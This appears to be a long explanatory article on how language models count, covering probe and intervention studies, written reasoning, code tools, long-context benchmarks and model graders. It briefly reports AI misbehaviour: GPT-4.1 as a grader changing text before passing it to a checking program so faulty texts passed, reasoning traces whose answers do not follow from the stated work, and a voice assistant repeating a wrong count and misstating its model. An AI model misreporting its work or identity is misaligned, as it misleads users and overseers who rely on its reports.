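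In a row of identical items, the vectors in Qwen 2.5 7B encoded each item's position in the count. The fourth item's vector gave the answer 4 with a probability of 1.00, and the ninth's gave 9 with a probability of 0.84. In lists of different items, the first three positions were just as clear, but the probability of the right number fell to 0.69 for the fourth item and 0.12 for the ninth.

The model appears to pass this number along from item to item. In one experiment, Hasani and colleagues replaced the vectors of the first few items in a list with those of the last few items in another list. For example, if the vectors of the last two items in a six-item list replace those of the first two items in a second list, the vector of the second list's third item encodes 7 instead of 3. It would still encode 3 if it recorded only the item's place in the text.

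Qwen stores the total mainly in the last item's vector. Erasing that vector lowered the probability of the right answer by 0.95 on average, while erasing the vectors of the question after the list lowered it by only 0.03. Qwen had therefore formed a count before it reached the question, at least for these short lists of no more than nine items.

The vectors for small counts became distinct in early layers and those for larger counts only in later ones. The larger the counts, the closer together the vectors for neighbouring counts were. Bai and Mehrotra, in *Count Me If You Can* (2026), found the same crowding in two models with around 30 billion parameters, where the average vectors for neighbouring large counts were three to six times closer together than those for neighbouring small counts.

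A linear probe could still recover the large counts when the models answered wrongly. Suppressing parts of the late MLP blocks improved accuracy on large counts by up to 20% without harming small counts. The similar edit in Qwen 2.5 32B gave a worse result. Crowding could explain why a model confuses 58 with 59, because a small disturbance can move one vector to the other. It is a less natural explanation for errors of exactly 100.

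### Counting characters to break a line

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, can count well enough to predict where a line of text will break. Models need this ability to predict emails, source code and court rulings, which often have lines of limited width. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) gave Haiku prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, it predicted the line breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

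In one example the lines are at most 50 characters wide, and the current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". It has 42 characters, so 8 remain. The next word, "aluminum", needs 10 characters with its space and full stop, and Haiku predicts a line break. If the element is tin, the word fits and Haiku writes it.

The network does this in four steps:

1. Attention in the first layers adds up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break. Haiku has learned how many characters its tokens contain.
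2. The tokens for earlier line breaks hold the width of the lines they ended.
3. Attention compares the current count with that width and produces an estimate of the characters remaining.
4. Later layers combine this estimate with the length of the word that Haiku is about to write.

To see how Haiku stores the character count, the researchers averaged its vectors for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of the variation between them. The twists keep neighbouring counts well apart while the vectors stay about the same length. A straight line would be a poor way to store so many counts, because keeping neighbours far enough apart would make the vector for 150 about 150 times as long as the vector for 1.

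The curve also makes it simple to compare the count with the line width. An attention head (one of several parallel attention operations in a layer) rotates the curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. With an offset of three characters, a count of 47 would match a width of 50. The head then gives a high weight to the previous line break as the current line approaches its end. A single head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so several heads with different offsets divide the range.

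In the last step, the model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

Gurnee and colleagues confirmed that Haiku uses this count by editing the vectors. Replacing the six-dimensional part with the average for a different count changed whether Haiku broke the line. Erasing that part harmed Haiku's predictions of line breaks far more than its other predictions.

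Haiku compares this count with another internal quantity and doesn't have to express it as a number, so it avoids the output step where other studies locate the errors. The count is also only approximate. Probes that read it from an early layer are typically off by about five characters, so it might not be precise enough to answer "How many characters are in this line?" exactly.

Practice probably matters too, since wrapped text is common in training data. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated the test with five families of open models. Several recent families predicted the line breaks reliably, but even the largest version of GPT-2 was weak, and size alone did not determine how well a model did.

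### Count or length?

The high probe scores on simple lists are weaker evidence than they appear. If the instruction takes 30 tokens and every "apple" adds one, the prompt has 40 tokens with ten apples and 41 with eleven. A probe could then always get the right count by subtracting 30 from the prompt length, without any information about apples.

Venkatesh fitted the probes for repeated words to only 13 prompts of this kind, with 3 to 15 apples. Ait Hou and colleagues' lists of common words have the same weakness, because every common word in their examples takes one token. *Counting Circuits* (2026), a study of models that process images, similarly warns that a probe can exceed 99% accuracy on simple synthetic images before the model has processed the input at all.

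The models' own answers may depend on length too. Qwen 2.5 3B correctly counted ten apples, but it also answered 10 when a banana replaced one of them. When Ait Hou and colleagues put about 760 tokens of filler before lists of five words, Qwen 2.5 32B's accuracy fell only from 100% to 90%, so that model can't be relying on the length of the whole prompt. Models could still be using the length of the list itself as a shortcut.

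Dai and Fan gave six open-weight models sequences that mixed a target item with other items, and varied the number of targets and the total length independently. Linear probes could recover both quantities, and the probes' directions for the two were nearly perpendicular. The models therefore have a signal for the number of targets that is more than a measure of length.

That signal is rough, however. The probes came within one of the true number 43% to 86% of the time but were exactly right only 19% to 29% of the time. In four of the six models, the probes were more often within one of the true number than the model's own answers were, so some information about the count is lost before the output. But the probes gave the exact count more often than the model in only three of the six. A probe fitted to rows of identical items also failed on the mixed sequences, as would happen if it relied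 partly on length.

On mixed sequences, the probe results therefore support at most an approximate count that the models use imperfectly, which is not enough to claim that the models contain the exact count and fail to express it.

Even that signal deteriorates when rows are longer than a model's counting capacity. Within the capacity, probes in early layers gave the exact count 69% to 96% of the time, and probes in the last layer were right 20 to 50 percentage points less often. Beyond it, no probe in any layer gave the exact count more than 11% of the time. The early-layer readings still rose as rows grew longer, but by only 0.3 to 0.5 per added item in five models and by even less in the sixth. The last-layer readings fell as the true count rose in all six models.

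Dai and Fan fitted these probes only to rows within each model's capacity, and the list study showed that probes can fail outside the range they were fitted to. The low scores therefore don't prove that the exact count is absent from long rows, but there is no good evidence that it is present either.

### Edits that moved the answer and edits that did not

Changing a vector while the model runs shows whether the model depends on it. Dai and Fan tried this at several places in the six models.

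| Edit | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| Shift the final token's vector along the direction the probe reads | almost none in any model |
| Replace the final token's whole vector in the last layer with one from another row | starts with the other row's answer in all trials |
| Shift the running count at every item, in the middle layers | moves in three of the six models |
| Replace the vectors of the last 8 to 12 items with those from another row | often continues from the other row's count (three models tested) |

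The first result is a problem for studies that rely on probes at the final token. Dai and Fan moved the probe's reading by as much as 20 items, but the models gave the same answers. These models therefore do not use the direction that the probe reads to produce the count.

The second edit shows little about counting, because the vector already contains the finished answer by the last layer. The part of the vector that held this answer also held numbers the models had copied or looked up.

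The edits to the items themselves are more informative. In gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B, shifting the running count by one item moved the answer by 0.20 to 0.52. Random changes of the same size usually had much less effect. The edits hardly changed the other three models' answers, perhaps because the experiment missed the layers that matter or because these models count in another way. Beyond a model's capacity, the edit had almost no effect in any of the six.

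The last edit tested whether a model continues counting from a transplanted state. Suppose the vectors of the last few items in a row of 20 are replaced with those from the end of a row of 30, and five more items follow. A model that continues from the transplanted count will answer 35, while one that counts from the text will answer 25. On new examples, gpt-oss-20b gave exactly the transplanted count plus the added items in 10 of 13 cases, Gemma 4 26B in 9 of 20 and gpt-oss-120b in 7 of 18.

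This agrees with the running count that Hasani and colleagues found in much shorter lists. It also shows that the count isn't stored in a single item. In gpt-oss-20b, transplanting one, two or four items had no effect, but transplanting eight did.

The same vectors may carry more than counts. Dai and Fan applied the edit to Gemma 4 26B while it tracked objects that swapped places. In 28% to 59% of its answers, the model then placed the affected objects where the other history would have put them, compared with 13% to 39% after a control edit that changed nothing. It could still report the swaps correctly from the text. Gemma may therefore count with the same machinery it uses to track other things that change as it reads, rather than with a dedicated counter.

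## Do written reasoning and code fix the errors?

If a model's internal count becomes unreliable after a few dozen items, the model can write the count down as it goes or use a program to count. Written reasoning helps a lot when the items differ but much less when they are identical. A program counts exactly, but it counts only what its rule defines as an item.

### Two ways to count 24 items in writing

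Take this list of 24 fruits:

> pear, fig, plum, lime, date, kiwi, lime, pear, kiwi, fig, plum, date, pear, lime, fig, kiwi, date, plum, kiwi, pear, date, lime, plum, fig

A model can number the items, writing "1 pear, 2 fig, 3 plum" and so on up to "24 fig". At each step it only has to find the next item and add one to the last number it wrote. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) compares this to how a recurrent network can update a counter with every token it reads.

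Numbering goes wrong when the model loses its place. "Fig, plum" occurs twice in the list, as items 2 and 3 and as items 10 and 11. After "2 fig, 3 plum", a model that looks for the item that follows "fig, plum" may find the later pair and write "4 date". It then skips eight items and ends at 16. If it instead writes "12 lime" after "10 fig, 11 plum", it returns to the fourth item, counts eight items twice and ends at 32. The written numbers have no gap in either case, so the mistake is hard to notice.

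The model can also split the list, count the parts and add the results. With groups of five, a list of 24 items gives 5 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 4 = 24. Each part is small enough for most models to count immediately. But the model can count an item at a boundary twice or skip it, which gives 25 or 23. It also gets 25 if it assumes the last group is full.

### When the items differ

In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how written reasoning affects counting when a model can tell the items apart. They scattered 1 to 20 short records, each giving a different city's audit score, through essays of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens and asked the models to count the records. They compared reasoning on and off in ten open-weight models and in two pairs of related models.

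Without reasoning, median accuracy in the shortest passages fell from 100% for 3 records to 30% for 10 and 0% for 20. Reasoning raised average accuracy across all conditions by 28 to 63 percentage points. Qwen3-8B, for example, rose from 45.3% to 96.5%.

The remaining errors add up over the steps, as they do when a model sorts emails. With an independent 1% chance of mishandling each record, a model would count 24 records exactly 79% of the time and 100 records 37% of the time. Longer passages seem to raise the error rate per record, and they can also make the reasoning run on. When a passage of 100,000 tokens contained a single record, Qwen3-32B was right 22 times out of 30 without reasoning and only 14 times with it. In 12 of the 16 failures, it used up its 4,096 output tokens, mostly by repeating phrases. (The passage was about three times as long as the model's original context window.)

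When Qwen3-8B reasons in writing, some attention heads concentrate on the next record just before the model writes it down. Without reasoning, the corresponding heads spread their attention over all the records. Shan and colleagues also tested where the final number comes from. Accuracy stayed at 97% when they erased the internal vectors for the records but kept those for the written reasoning, and fell to 1% when they erased the vectors for the reasoning instead. The model therefore takes its total from the written reasoning and no longer needs the passage.

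The notes don't have to contain numbers. The researchers took reasoning that listed the cities without numbering them and replaced the vectors of one listed item with those of the next. In 24 of 30 trials, Qwen3-8B then skipped a record, as if that record were already on the list.

### When the items are identical

Dai and Fan compared how well 77 models counted rows of identical letters with reasoning on and off. The median change in counting capacity was zero, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens. For the middle half of the models, the change ranged from a loss of 3 items to a gain of 7. Capacity rose by more than half in seven models and fell by more than a third in two.

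| Model | Capacity, reasoning off | Capacity, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12 | at least 70 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36 | at least 72 |
| GPT-5.2 | 113 | 152 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra Pro | 174 | 120 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 83 | at least 41 |

Smaller differences, such as GPT-5.4's, are within the usual variation between scans. The "at least" figures are lower bounds for models that used up their output allowance. Dai and Fan quadrupled the allowance for all 16 such models, but the median change rose only from zero to one item.

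Some models write out their count in the reply when reasoning is off, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in a separate test. For these models, comparing results with reasoning on and off partly compares two kinds of written counting.

Dai and Fan attribute the lack of improvement to missing landmarks. In the fruit list, the note "12 date" refers to the date that follows "fig, plum". In a row of identical letters, the note "12 a" could refer to any of the letters, so the model can't use it to find its place again.

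In a contrasting task, models read a series of swaps among four objects and report where the objects end up. Each swap has its own text, so a model can write down the positions after the seventh swap and then look up the eighth. Reasoning raised the number of swaps that 12 of 13 models could handle, by a median factor of 4.6. The corresponding factor for counting was 1.07.

Missing landmarks are probably only part of the problem. Claude Sonnet 5 can copy a row of 448 letters into a tool call, so it should be able to number the letters as it copies them. Yet its counting capacity with reasoning is only 89. Either the added numbers make copying less reliable, or the model doesn't use this method.

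The reasoning texts provide some evidence of what models do instead. Dai and Fan used a language model to help classify 697 texts that led to wrong answers. In 247, the model counted its own output. It wrote out a numbered list or a copy of the row and reported where that text stopped, often at a round number. One model counted to 1,000 before noting that it still had to count the actual string. In another 151, the model did count but made a mistake, most often by getting the size of the last group wrong. In 140, the model kept rechecking until it reached its output limit.

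In 434 of the 697 texts, the final number didn't follow from the visible reasoning. Even correct answers sometimes didn't follow from it. One model with a capacity of 132 stopped counting at 93 and then answered 198, which was correct. Some providers show only a summary of the reasoning, which may explain part of the mismatch.

### Adding separators to the list

If identical items lack landmarks, someone can add them. Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy*, divided rows of a repeated noun with vertical bars, as in "apple, apple, apple | apple, apple". Each part had 6 to 9 items for open-weight models and 15 to 25 for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had to report the count for each part and then the sum. ("System 2" is a term from psychology for slow, deliberate thinking.)

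The table shows the percentage of exact totals for the longest lists each model received.

| Model | Items | Plain list, answer only | Plain list, with steps | Split list, answer only | Split list, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 41–50 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 41–50 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 26 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41–50 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 91–100 | 24 | 26 | 11 | 86 |
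| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91–100 | 20 | 60 | 79 | 91 |

Most of the models needed both the bars and the written steps. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version trained for mathematics, scored higher on split lists of 41 to 50 items when it gave only the answer (75%) than when it wrote out the steps (52%).

The prompt for the plain list included an instruction to count step by step but none to number the items, so the low scores in that column don't show that careful numbering fails.

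Hasani and colleagues traced how the method works inside Qwen 2.5 7B. The running count they found in their earlier study restarts after each bar, so it stays small. The last item and comma of a part hold that part's count. When the model writes "part 2: 4", attention in the later layers carries the 4 from there into the text. To produce the total, the model attends mainly to these written numbers and hardly at all to the list.

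Researchers confirmed the last step, in which the model adds the written counts, by swapping the model's vectors for one count between two lists. One list had parts of 7, 4 and 8 items (19 in total), and the other had parts of 5, 6 and 3 (14 in total). After they swapped the vectors for the middle counts, the model tended to answer 21 for the first list and 12 for the second, which are the totals with 4 and 6 exchanged.

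This also suggests why splitting the list alone didn't help most models. Without written steps, a model has to add up several internal counts at once, and some models output only the largest one. For lists of 11 to 30 items, 44% of Llama 3 8B's wrong answers matched the size of the largest part.

Most of the remaining errors came from counting the parts rather than adding them. GPT-4o always added correctly, but it counted every part correctly only 89% of the time. Hasani and colleagues argue that splitting removes the fixed upper limit on counting, but errors still accumulate on longer lists. If GPT-4o counts 86% of lists of about 100 items correctly, and its errors are independent, it would count only 22% (0.86¹⁰) of lists of about 1,000 items correctly.

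The method also depends on someone placing the bars at suitable intervals, and a program that can do that could count the items itself. It is more useful as a template for text that already has divisions, such as the pages of a report or the months of a log.

### Leaving the count to a program

For the fruit list, a single expression in Python is enough:

`len(text.split(","))`

Code can count a list of 24 fruits exactly by splitting the text at its 23 commas, and it would be just as exact for 24,000. Xu and Ma found in 2024 that Python code solved their word-based counting tasks perfectly when they explicitly requested it.

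The splitting rule can still be wrong. If the list ends with a comma, the expression returns 25, because Python counts the empty piece after the last comma. An entry such as "plums, dried" also becomes two items. A model can catch many such errors by printing the first and last few pieces before it accepts the total.

The program should also open the original file, because a model that retypes the list may drop items. Even then, a simple rule can't capture categories that depend on meaning. A search for "refund" misses complaints that don't use the word and wrongly includes a customer's thanks for a quick refund.

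Code only helps if the model runs it, which a developer can encourage by keeping the text out of the prompt. *SWE-Pruner Pro* (2026) does this with Oolong, the benchmark on totalling many short texts. The model gets a question and a command line, and the texts stay in a read-only file that it can search, sort and count with standard commands. It typically runs 3 to 14 commands per question. The model could still print the texts and count them itself, so this set-up makes it more likely to use a program but doesn't guarantee it.

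### Programs that call a language model

A program can count items by meaning by using a language model to label each one and then tallying the labels in code. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) presents a general system that can work this way. It stores the user's text as a variable in a Python session. The main model receives only basic information about the text, such as its length and first few lines, and writes code to inspect the rest. That code can loop over the text, send each piece to a language model and store the replies.

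They tested it on 50 Oolong questions, which required the model to sort a collection of short questions by the kind of answer each one needs. They also wrote 20 harder tasks in which the model had to find all pairs of entries that meet some condition. The table shows scores out of 100 and the average cost per task for GPT-5, with the smaller GPT-5-mini handling the calls.

| Set-up | Oolong, 131K tokens | Cost | Pairs, 32K tokens | Cost |
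|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reads the whole text | 44.0 | $0.14 | 0.1 | $0.16 |
| Code without model calls | 36.0 | $0.37 | 43.9 | $0.69 |
| Code with model calls | 56.0 | $0.43 | 58.0 | $0.33 |
| Code with up to three levels of calls | 58.0 | $0.51 | 76.0 | $0.39 |

Code alone did worse on Oolong than reading the text. Oolong's labels depend on meaning, and Zhang and colleagues observed that a model that couldn't call a language model from its code had to fall back on keywords. The gain from 44 to 56 is uncertain because there were only 50 questions, but the gain on the pairs task is far too large to be due to chance.

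Adding levels of calls can lower a model's score. The open-weight Qwen3-Coder scored 36 on Oolong when it read the text directly, 48 with one level of calls, and 26 with two. It often made syntax errors in its code, and further levels gave it more chances to make them.

Larger and newer tests also favor code. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) cites results for GPT-5 on 199 Oolong questions with inputs from 1,000 to 4 million tokens. GPT-5 scored 59.2 when given the full text, 64.4 as a recursive language model and 71.8 as a coding agent. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol also did much better on Oolong when Pham and colleagues let it run programs.

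A small reproduction shows that the method can also lower scores. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) tested 20 Oolong questions per condition on shorter texts of up to 65,536 tokens. Kimi K2 scored 86.6 when it read the text directly but 60.0 as a recursive language model. In one failure, it replied with a line of Python that would have printed the answer instead of the answer itself.

DeepSeek V3.2's score rose from 0 to 42.1 in the same test, but this is weak evidence that it counted better. Wang found that the model had already reached the answers when reading the text directly, and scored zero because it wrote long explanations instead of using the required format.

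### Time and money

For GPT-5, a typical run as a recursive language model cost less than reading the whole text. The average was higher because of a few runs in which the model had trouble reaching an answer. Run times vary even more. Kimi K2's reply with the line of Python took over 20 minutes. With two levels of calls, DeepSeek V3.2 took more than 12 minutes on one question because it wrote out labels and tallies in prose.

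Training can reduce this waste. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 1,000 recorded runs of a larger model, which improved its scores on four tasks by a median of 28% and made it more than three times as fast.

A developer can also have ordinary software run the loop instead of the model. In *LCM* (2026), the main model makes a single request that names a file, an instruction and the form of the output. The software then goes through the file and applies the instruction to every entry, using a smaller model for work such as classification. The main model can't skip an entry or stop early, because it doesn't control the loop.

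Dividing a very long document among several agents can save money. Sandlund points out that when each agent reads a piece of limited size, the total work grows in proportion to the document's length. In standard attention, which compares every token with all earlier ones, the work grows with the square of the length. A document ten times as long therefore takes ten times the work when it is divided, instead of up to a hundred times. When a plain rule defines the items, a program can count a million lines in about a second, and no model has to read the document.

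## What do counting errors mean for evaluating and deploying models?

A program can do the counting once someone notices that a task requires it. Miscounts would matter far more if they reflected a wider weakness, so that a model that loses count after 90 letters also loses track of a long task. Dai and Fan suggest that they may, and tested this by comparing counting capacity with many other scores.

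### From miscounting to general unreliability

The argument has four steps:

1. Models lose count of identical items at lengths far below their context windows.
2. Counting such items takes a running value that every item changes and no item records.
3. Long tasks take running values of the same kind.
4. A model that loses count early will therefore fail at long tasks.

The measured capacities show that models lose count of identical letters, a task designed to require a running value. It is much less clear whether long tasks require one. Dai and Fan give the example of a research hypothesis that draws on every result so far, including the failures. But in ordinary work, much of the information a model needs to track is labelled and written down in the text. A coding agent that has repaired 12 of 40 failing tests can run them again and see which ones still fail. Dai and Fan acknowledge that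 they have not shown counting to be necessary or sufficient for long tasks, so their argument rests mostly on correlations.

The strongest correlation is with a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's time horizon estimates how long a task a model can complete, in terms of the time a skilled person would need. Across 24 models, counting capacity and time horizon have a rank correlation of 0.83. Since better models tend to be better at everything, Dai and Fan controlled for general capability, using an index that the research group Epoch AI computes from more than 50 benchmarks. The partial correlation is

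r = (r_ch − r_cg·r_hg) / √((1 − r_cg²)(1 − r_hg²))

where *c* is counting capacity, *h* the time horizon and *g* general capability. Values of about 0.66 for r_cg and 0.91 for r_hg reproduce the published result:

(0.83 − 0.66 × 0.91) / √((1 − 0.66²)(1 − 0.91²)) ≈ 0.74

So among models of similar general capability, those that count further also tend to complete longer tasks.

Dai and Fan found this link by screening 66 benchmarks, and a search that wide can turn up a strong correlation by chance. If there were no link, the probability of a correlation this strong would be about 0.00005 for a single benchmark, or 0.003 after multiplying by 66, so screening alone is unlikely to explain it. However, the calculation treats the 24 models as independent, although 11 come from OpenAI and 6 from Anthropic, and successive versions of a model probably have a lot in common.

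It is also uncertain whether counting capacity helps predict a new model's time horizon. Dai and Fan predicted the horizons of each company's models using data from the other companies' models. The general index alone explained 81% of the variation, and adding counting capacity raised this to 90%. But when they resampled the models at random and repeated the calculation, the 95% interval for the change ran from a loss of 24 percentage points to a gain of 30.

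Individual models depart widely from the trend:

| Model | Counting capacity | Time horizon in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 627 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 622 | 719 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152 | 352 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 48 | 7 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 43 | 224 |

GPT-5.1 Codex Max has a time horizon 32 times as long as GPT-4o's, but the two models can count about equally far. The time horizon of the Claude Opus models rose sevenfold over four releases while their counting capacity stayed near 600.

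### Grids, swaps and two tasks at once

Dai and Fan also gave 29 models six tasks on small grids, such as counting the cells with a certain digit and recoloring a grid by a stated rule. They used each model's counting capacity to predict its limit on each task. On average, the limits rose in proportion to capacity, with a slope of 1.00 on a logarithmic scale (95% interval 0.46 to 1.51).

Results scatter widely around that average, with a typical error of a factor of 4.6. GPT-5.4 can count about twice as far as GPT-5.6 Sol, but its median limit was only 0.06 times the predicted one, while GPT-5.6 Sol's was three times the predicted one. The six grid tasks ranked the models in nearly the same order, but each agreed only moderately with counting, so they seem to measure a shared ability distinct from counting. Unfamiliar formats may also contribute to the scatter. Claude Opus 4.7 can count well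 over 100 letters but failed at least one grid task with only four objects, and Dai and Fan suspect that it misread what the task required.

In the object-swapping test with written reasoning off, models that could count further also followed more swaps, with a rank correlation of 0.66 across 22 models. Most of this correlation comes from differences between companies. The correlation falls to 0.31 without the five Anthropic models, and to 0.24 when each company's average is subtracted from its models' scores. OpenAI's models followed four to seven swaps whether they could count to 25 or to 210. With reasoning on, which is how most agents run, the correlation was 0.31, and its 95% interval included zero.

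A more direct test is to make a model count while it does another task. If both tasks draw on the same capacity, the model should count less well. Claude Sonnet 5's average counting capacity fell from 95 to 63 when it also had to follow a chain of links from word to word, but only to 85 when it had to answer a question about a passage of text. Gemini 3.7 Flash's fell from 357 to 291 with a grid task, but it also fell to 324 when the prompt already gave the grid's answer, and the difference between 291 and 324 could be due to chance. The other combinations had no clear effect. This is some evidence of a shared capacity in Claude Sonnet 5, and very little in Gemini 3.7 Flash.

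### Major results from models that lose count

Models have also solved hard problems despite their trouble with counting. Willison (2026) quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who learned that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks. That model loses count at around 620 letters. It is one of the best in the catalogue at counting, though, so this example shows only that a model that sometimes loses count can still be useful for difficult work.

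Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports a larger result. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions with three terms each. The new algorithm refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm with no human input, in 14 million tokens of output.

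Dai and Fan tested only models that companies offer to outside users, so they did not measure this one's counting capacity. The result is still evidence against the claim that long tasks need an unwritten tally. A proof consists of named statements that a model can look up again, much like the swaps in the tracking task, and the program Lean checked the finished argument. Under those conditions, a model can evidently do very long tasks. For someone choosing a model, a low counting capacity is therefore a reason to test it on tasks that depend on a tally, but it does not show how well the model does other tasks.

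Good scores on other benchmarks do not show that a model can count. Counting capacity has a rank correlation of only 0.24 with scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and 0.31 with scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software. Over three releases of Claude Opus, counting capacity fell from 622 to 133 while scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, rose.

### What long-context tests leave out

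Many tests with long inputs only check whether a model can find a few facts. The best-known one, Needle in a Haystack, hides a single fact at different depths of a long text. A model can pass by finding that one sentence, but counting requires it to take every item in the text into account.

Many other tests don't control where the important text is. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 11 long-context benchmarks. Position is a main variable only in Needle in a Haystack and RULER, and both mostly test retrieval. Two reasoning benchmarks control position in part, one collection mixes controlled and uncontrolled tasks, and the other six leave the relevant text wherever it occurs in the source documents. An average score on such a benchmark can hide a model's failure to use information in the middle of its input.

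In May 2026, the researchers also checked what four companies had published about their latest models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1. They looked for seven families of long-context benmarks for each model. Of the 28 possible entries, none was in a main results table, though four were in tables for base models or design experiments. By contrast, seven benchmarks for agents and coding filled 20 of 28 possible entries. The audit covered only Chinese companies, so it doesn't show what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google report.

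Zhang and colleagues tested whether a problem's position in a long text affects how well models reason by placing a school mathematics problem either in the middle or at the end. The table shows the percentage of problems the four newer models answered correctly when the text was 64,000 tokens long.

| Model | Solved problems around it: end | Middle | Unanswered problems around it: end | Middle |
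|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 | 96 | 100 | 82 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 94 | 96 | 98 | 64 |
| GLM-5.1 | 96 | 98 | 100 | 50 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100 | 68 | 84 | 30 |

MiMo-v2-Flash, an older model, scored 96% when the question came at the end of a text made up of solved problems, but 8% when it came in the middle. It did equally well in both positions when the surrounding text was ordinary prose.

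When the problem was repeated at the end of 8,000 tokens of text, all nine models in the study scored within 4 points of their usual accuracy for problems placed there, so they could clearly do the mathematics. Many of the errors came from answering the wrong problem. Among the five older models, 76% of wrong answers to problems in the middle of the text matched the answer to a surrounding problem, compared with 22% for problems at the end. The test therefore partly measures whether a model can pick out the right question among similar ones, a difficulty that also arises in real files of similar records. Each figure comes from only 50 problems, so differences of 10 points may be chance.

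### Models as graders of counts

Developers often use a language model to grade another model's output, including whether it respects a word limit. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, tested how well this works on 820 short pieces of writing, of which 429 broke at least one requirement. The requirements included word counts, keywords, topic and tone. The researchers compared three ways of using GPT-4.1:

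| Method | Faulty texts passed (of 429) | Good texts rejected (of 391) | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judges the whole text | 347 | 2 | 69.1% |
| Model judges each requirement separately | 81 | 49 | 84.0% |
| Programs check what they can, model judges the rest | 23 | 18 | 94.8% |

The F1 score combines the share of approved texts that are good with the share of good texts that the grader approves. A grader that approved everything would score 64.6%, only slightly below GPT-4.1's 69.1%. Much of the improvement came from judging the requirements separately. The programs, which GPT-4.1 wrote, then cut the number of faulty texts that passed from 81 to 23.

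Word limits were one of eight kinds of requirement that a program could check, so these are not error rates for counting alone. But Su and colleagues observed that GPT-4.1 tended to estimate the number of words instead of counting them. The remaining 23 faulty texts passed because GPT-4.1 changed the text while handing it to the program, which correctly approved the changed version. The approach also needs a capable model. GPT-4o mini did worse with it than without it, partly because it often misjudged which requirements a program could check.

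GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer graders may do better. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *IF-RewardBench* that judges had more trouble with subjective requirements, such as style, than with objective ones. Their best judge, Gemini 3 Pro, had an F1 score of 0.68 for spotting violated requirements, not far below the 0.74 of human graders. This is consistent with the weak results on word limits, since some objective requirements are much easier to check than a 300-word limit.

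Overall accuracy can also make a grader look better than it is. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) contains 653 requirements, 555 of which the text fully met. A grader that approved every requirement would be right 85% of the time and never catch a violation. In the study, good overall performance did not guarantee equally reliable detection of violated or partly met requirements. Anyone who uses a model to check counts should therefore test it on texts known to be too long or too short.

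Poor control of length can also distort grades for quality. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports that first drafts came within 10% of the requested length 60% of the time for gpt-oss-120b but only 7% of the time for GLM-4.5-Air. Four judges preferred the longer summary in about 74% of the pairs in which they chose a winner. That share fell to about 57% after a word-counting program enforced the length. Some longer drafts may have been better because they contained more, but comparing summaries of different lengths can't separate the effect of better content from a bias toward length.

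Programs that check models' output can also make mistakes. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) describes a checker that split text at every full stop, including those inside computer code. Given five sentences and a block of code, it counted eight sentences. The study found 503 cases in which code blocks had caused errors in its checkers, and recommends removing the code before counting. Another checker missed lists numbered in words rather than digits.

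### Records, line numbers and a voice assistant

A company that uses a model to pick out complaints among customer emails can correct the total for labelling errors if it knows how common they are. Let *N* be the number of emails, *C* the number of real complaints, *m* the share of complaints the model misses and *f* the share of other emails it wrongly labels as complaints. The average reported total is then

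T = C(1 − m) + (N − C)f

and solving for the true number gives

C = (T − fN) / (1 − m − f)

If a model reports 54 complaints in 500 emails and both of its error rates are 1%, the corrected total is (54 − 5)/0.98 = 50. The company can estimate the error rates by having people label a random sample of emails, but the sample has to be large because small differences in these rates change the result. If the model wrongly labeled 2% of the other emails as complaints instead of 1%, the corrected total would be about 45. Researchers who use a model to annotate interviews or articles face the same problem.

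In code editing, a model that gets a line number wrong can change the wrong part of a program. Claude Opus 4.6 often chose the wrong one of two short branches when asked for the second to last, so an editing tool that prints a number beside each line is safer than one that lets the model count. But printed numbers go out of date when lines are added or removed. If an agent deletes line 40 and then line 90 by the original numbering, the second deletion removes what used to be line 91. The agent can avoid this by working from the bottom up or by rereading the file after every change.

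It can be hard to know which model is counting when someone uses a voice assistant. In *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, Landymore (2026) describes a September 2026 video in which a user asked ChatGPT's Voice mode how many *e*'s are in "seventeen". It answered three instead of four, and gave the same answer after spelling the word out correctly. The assistant also presented itself as running on GPT-6.

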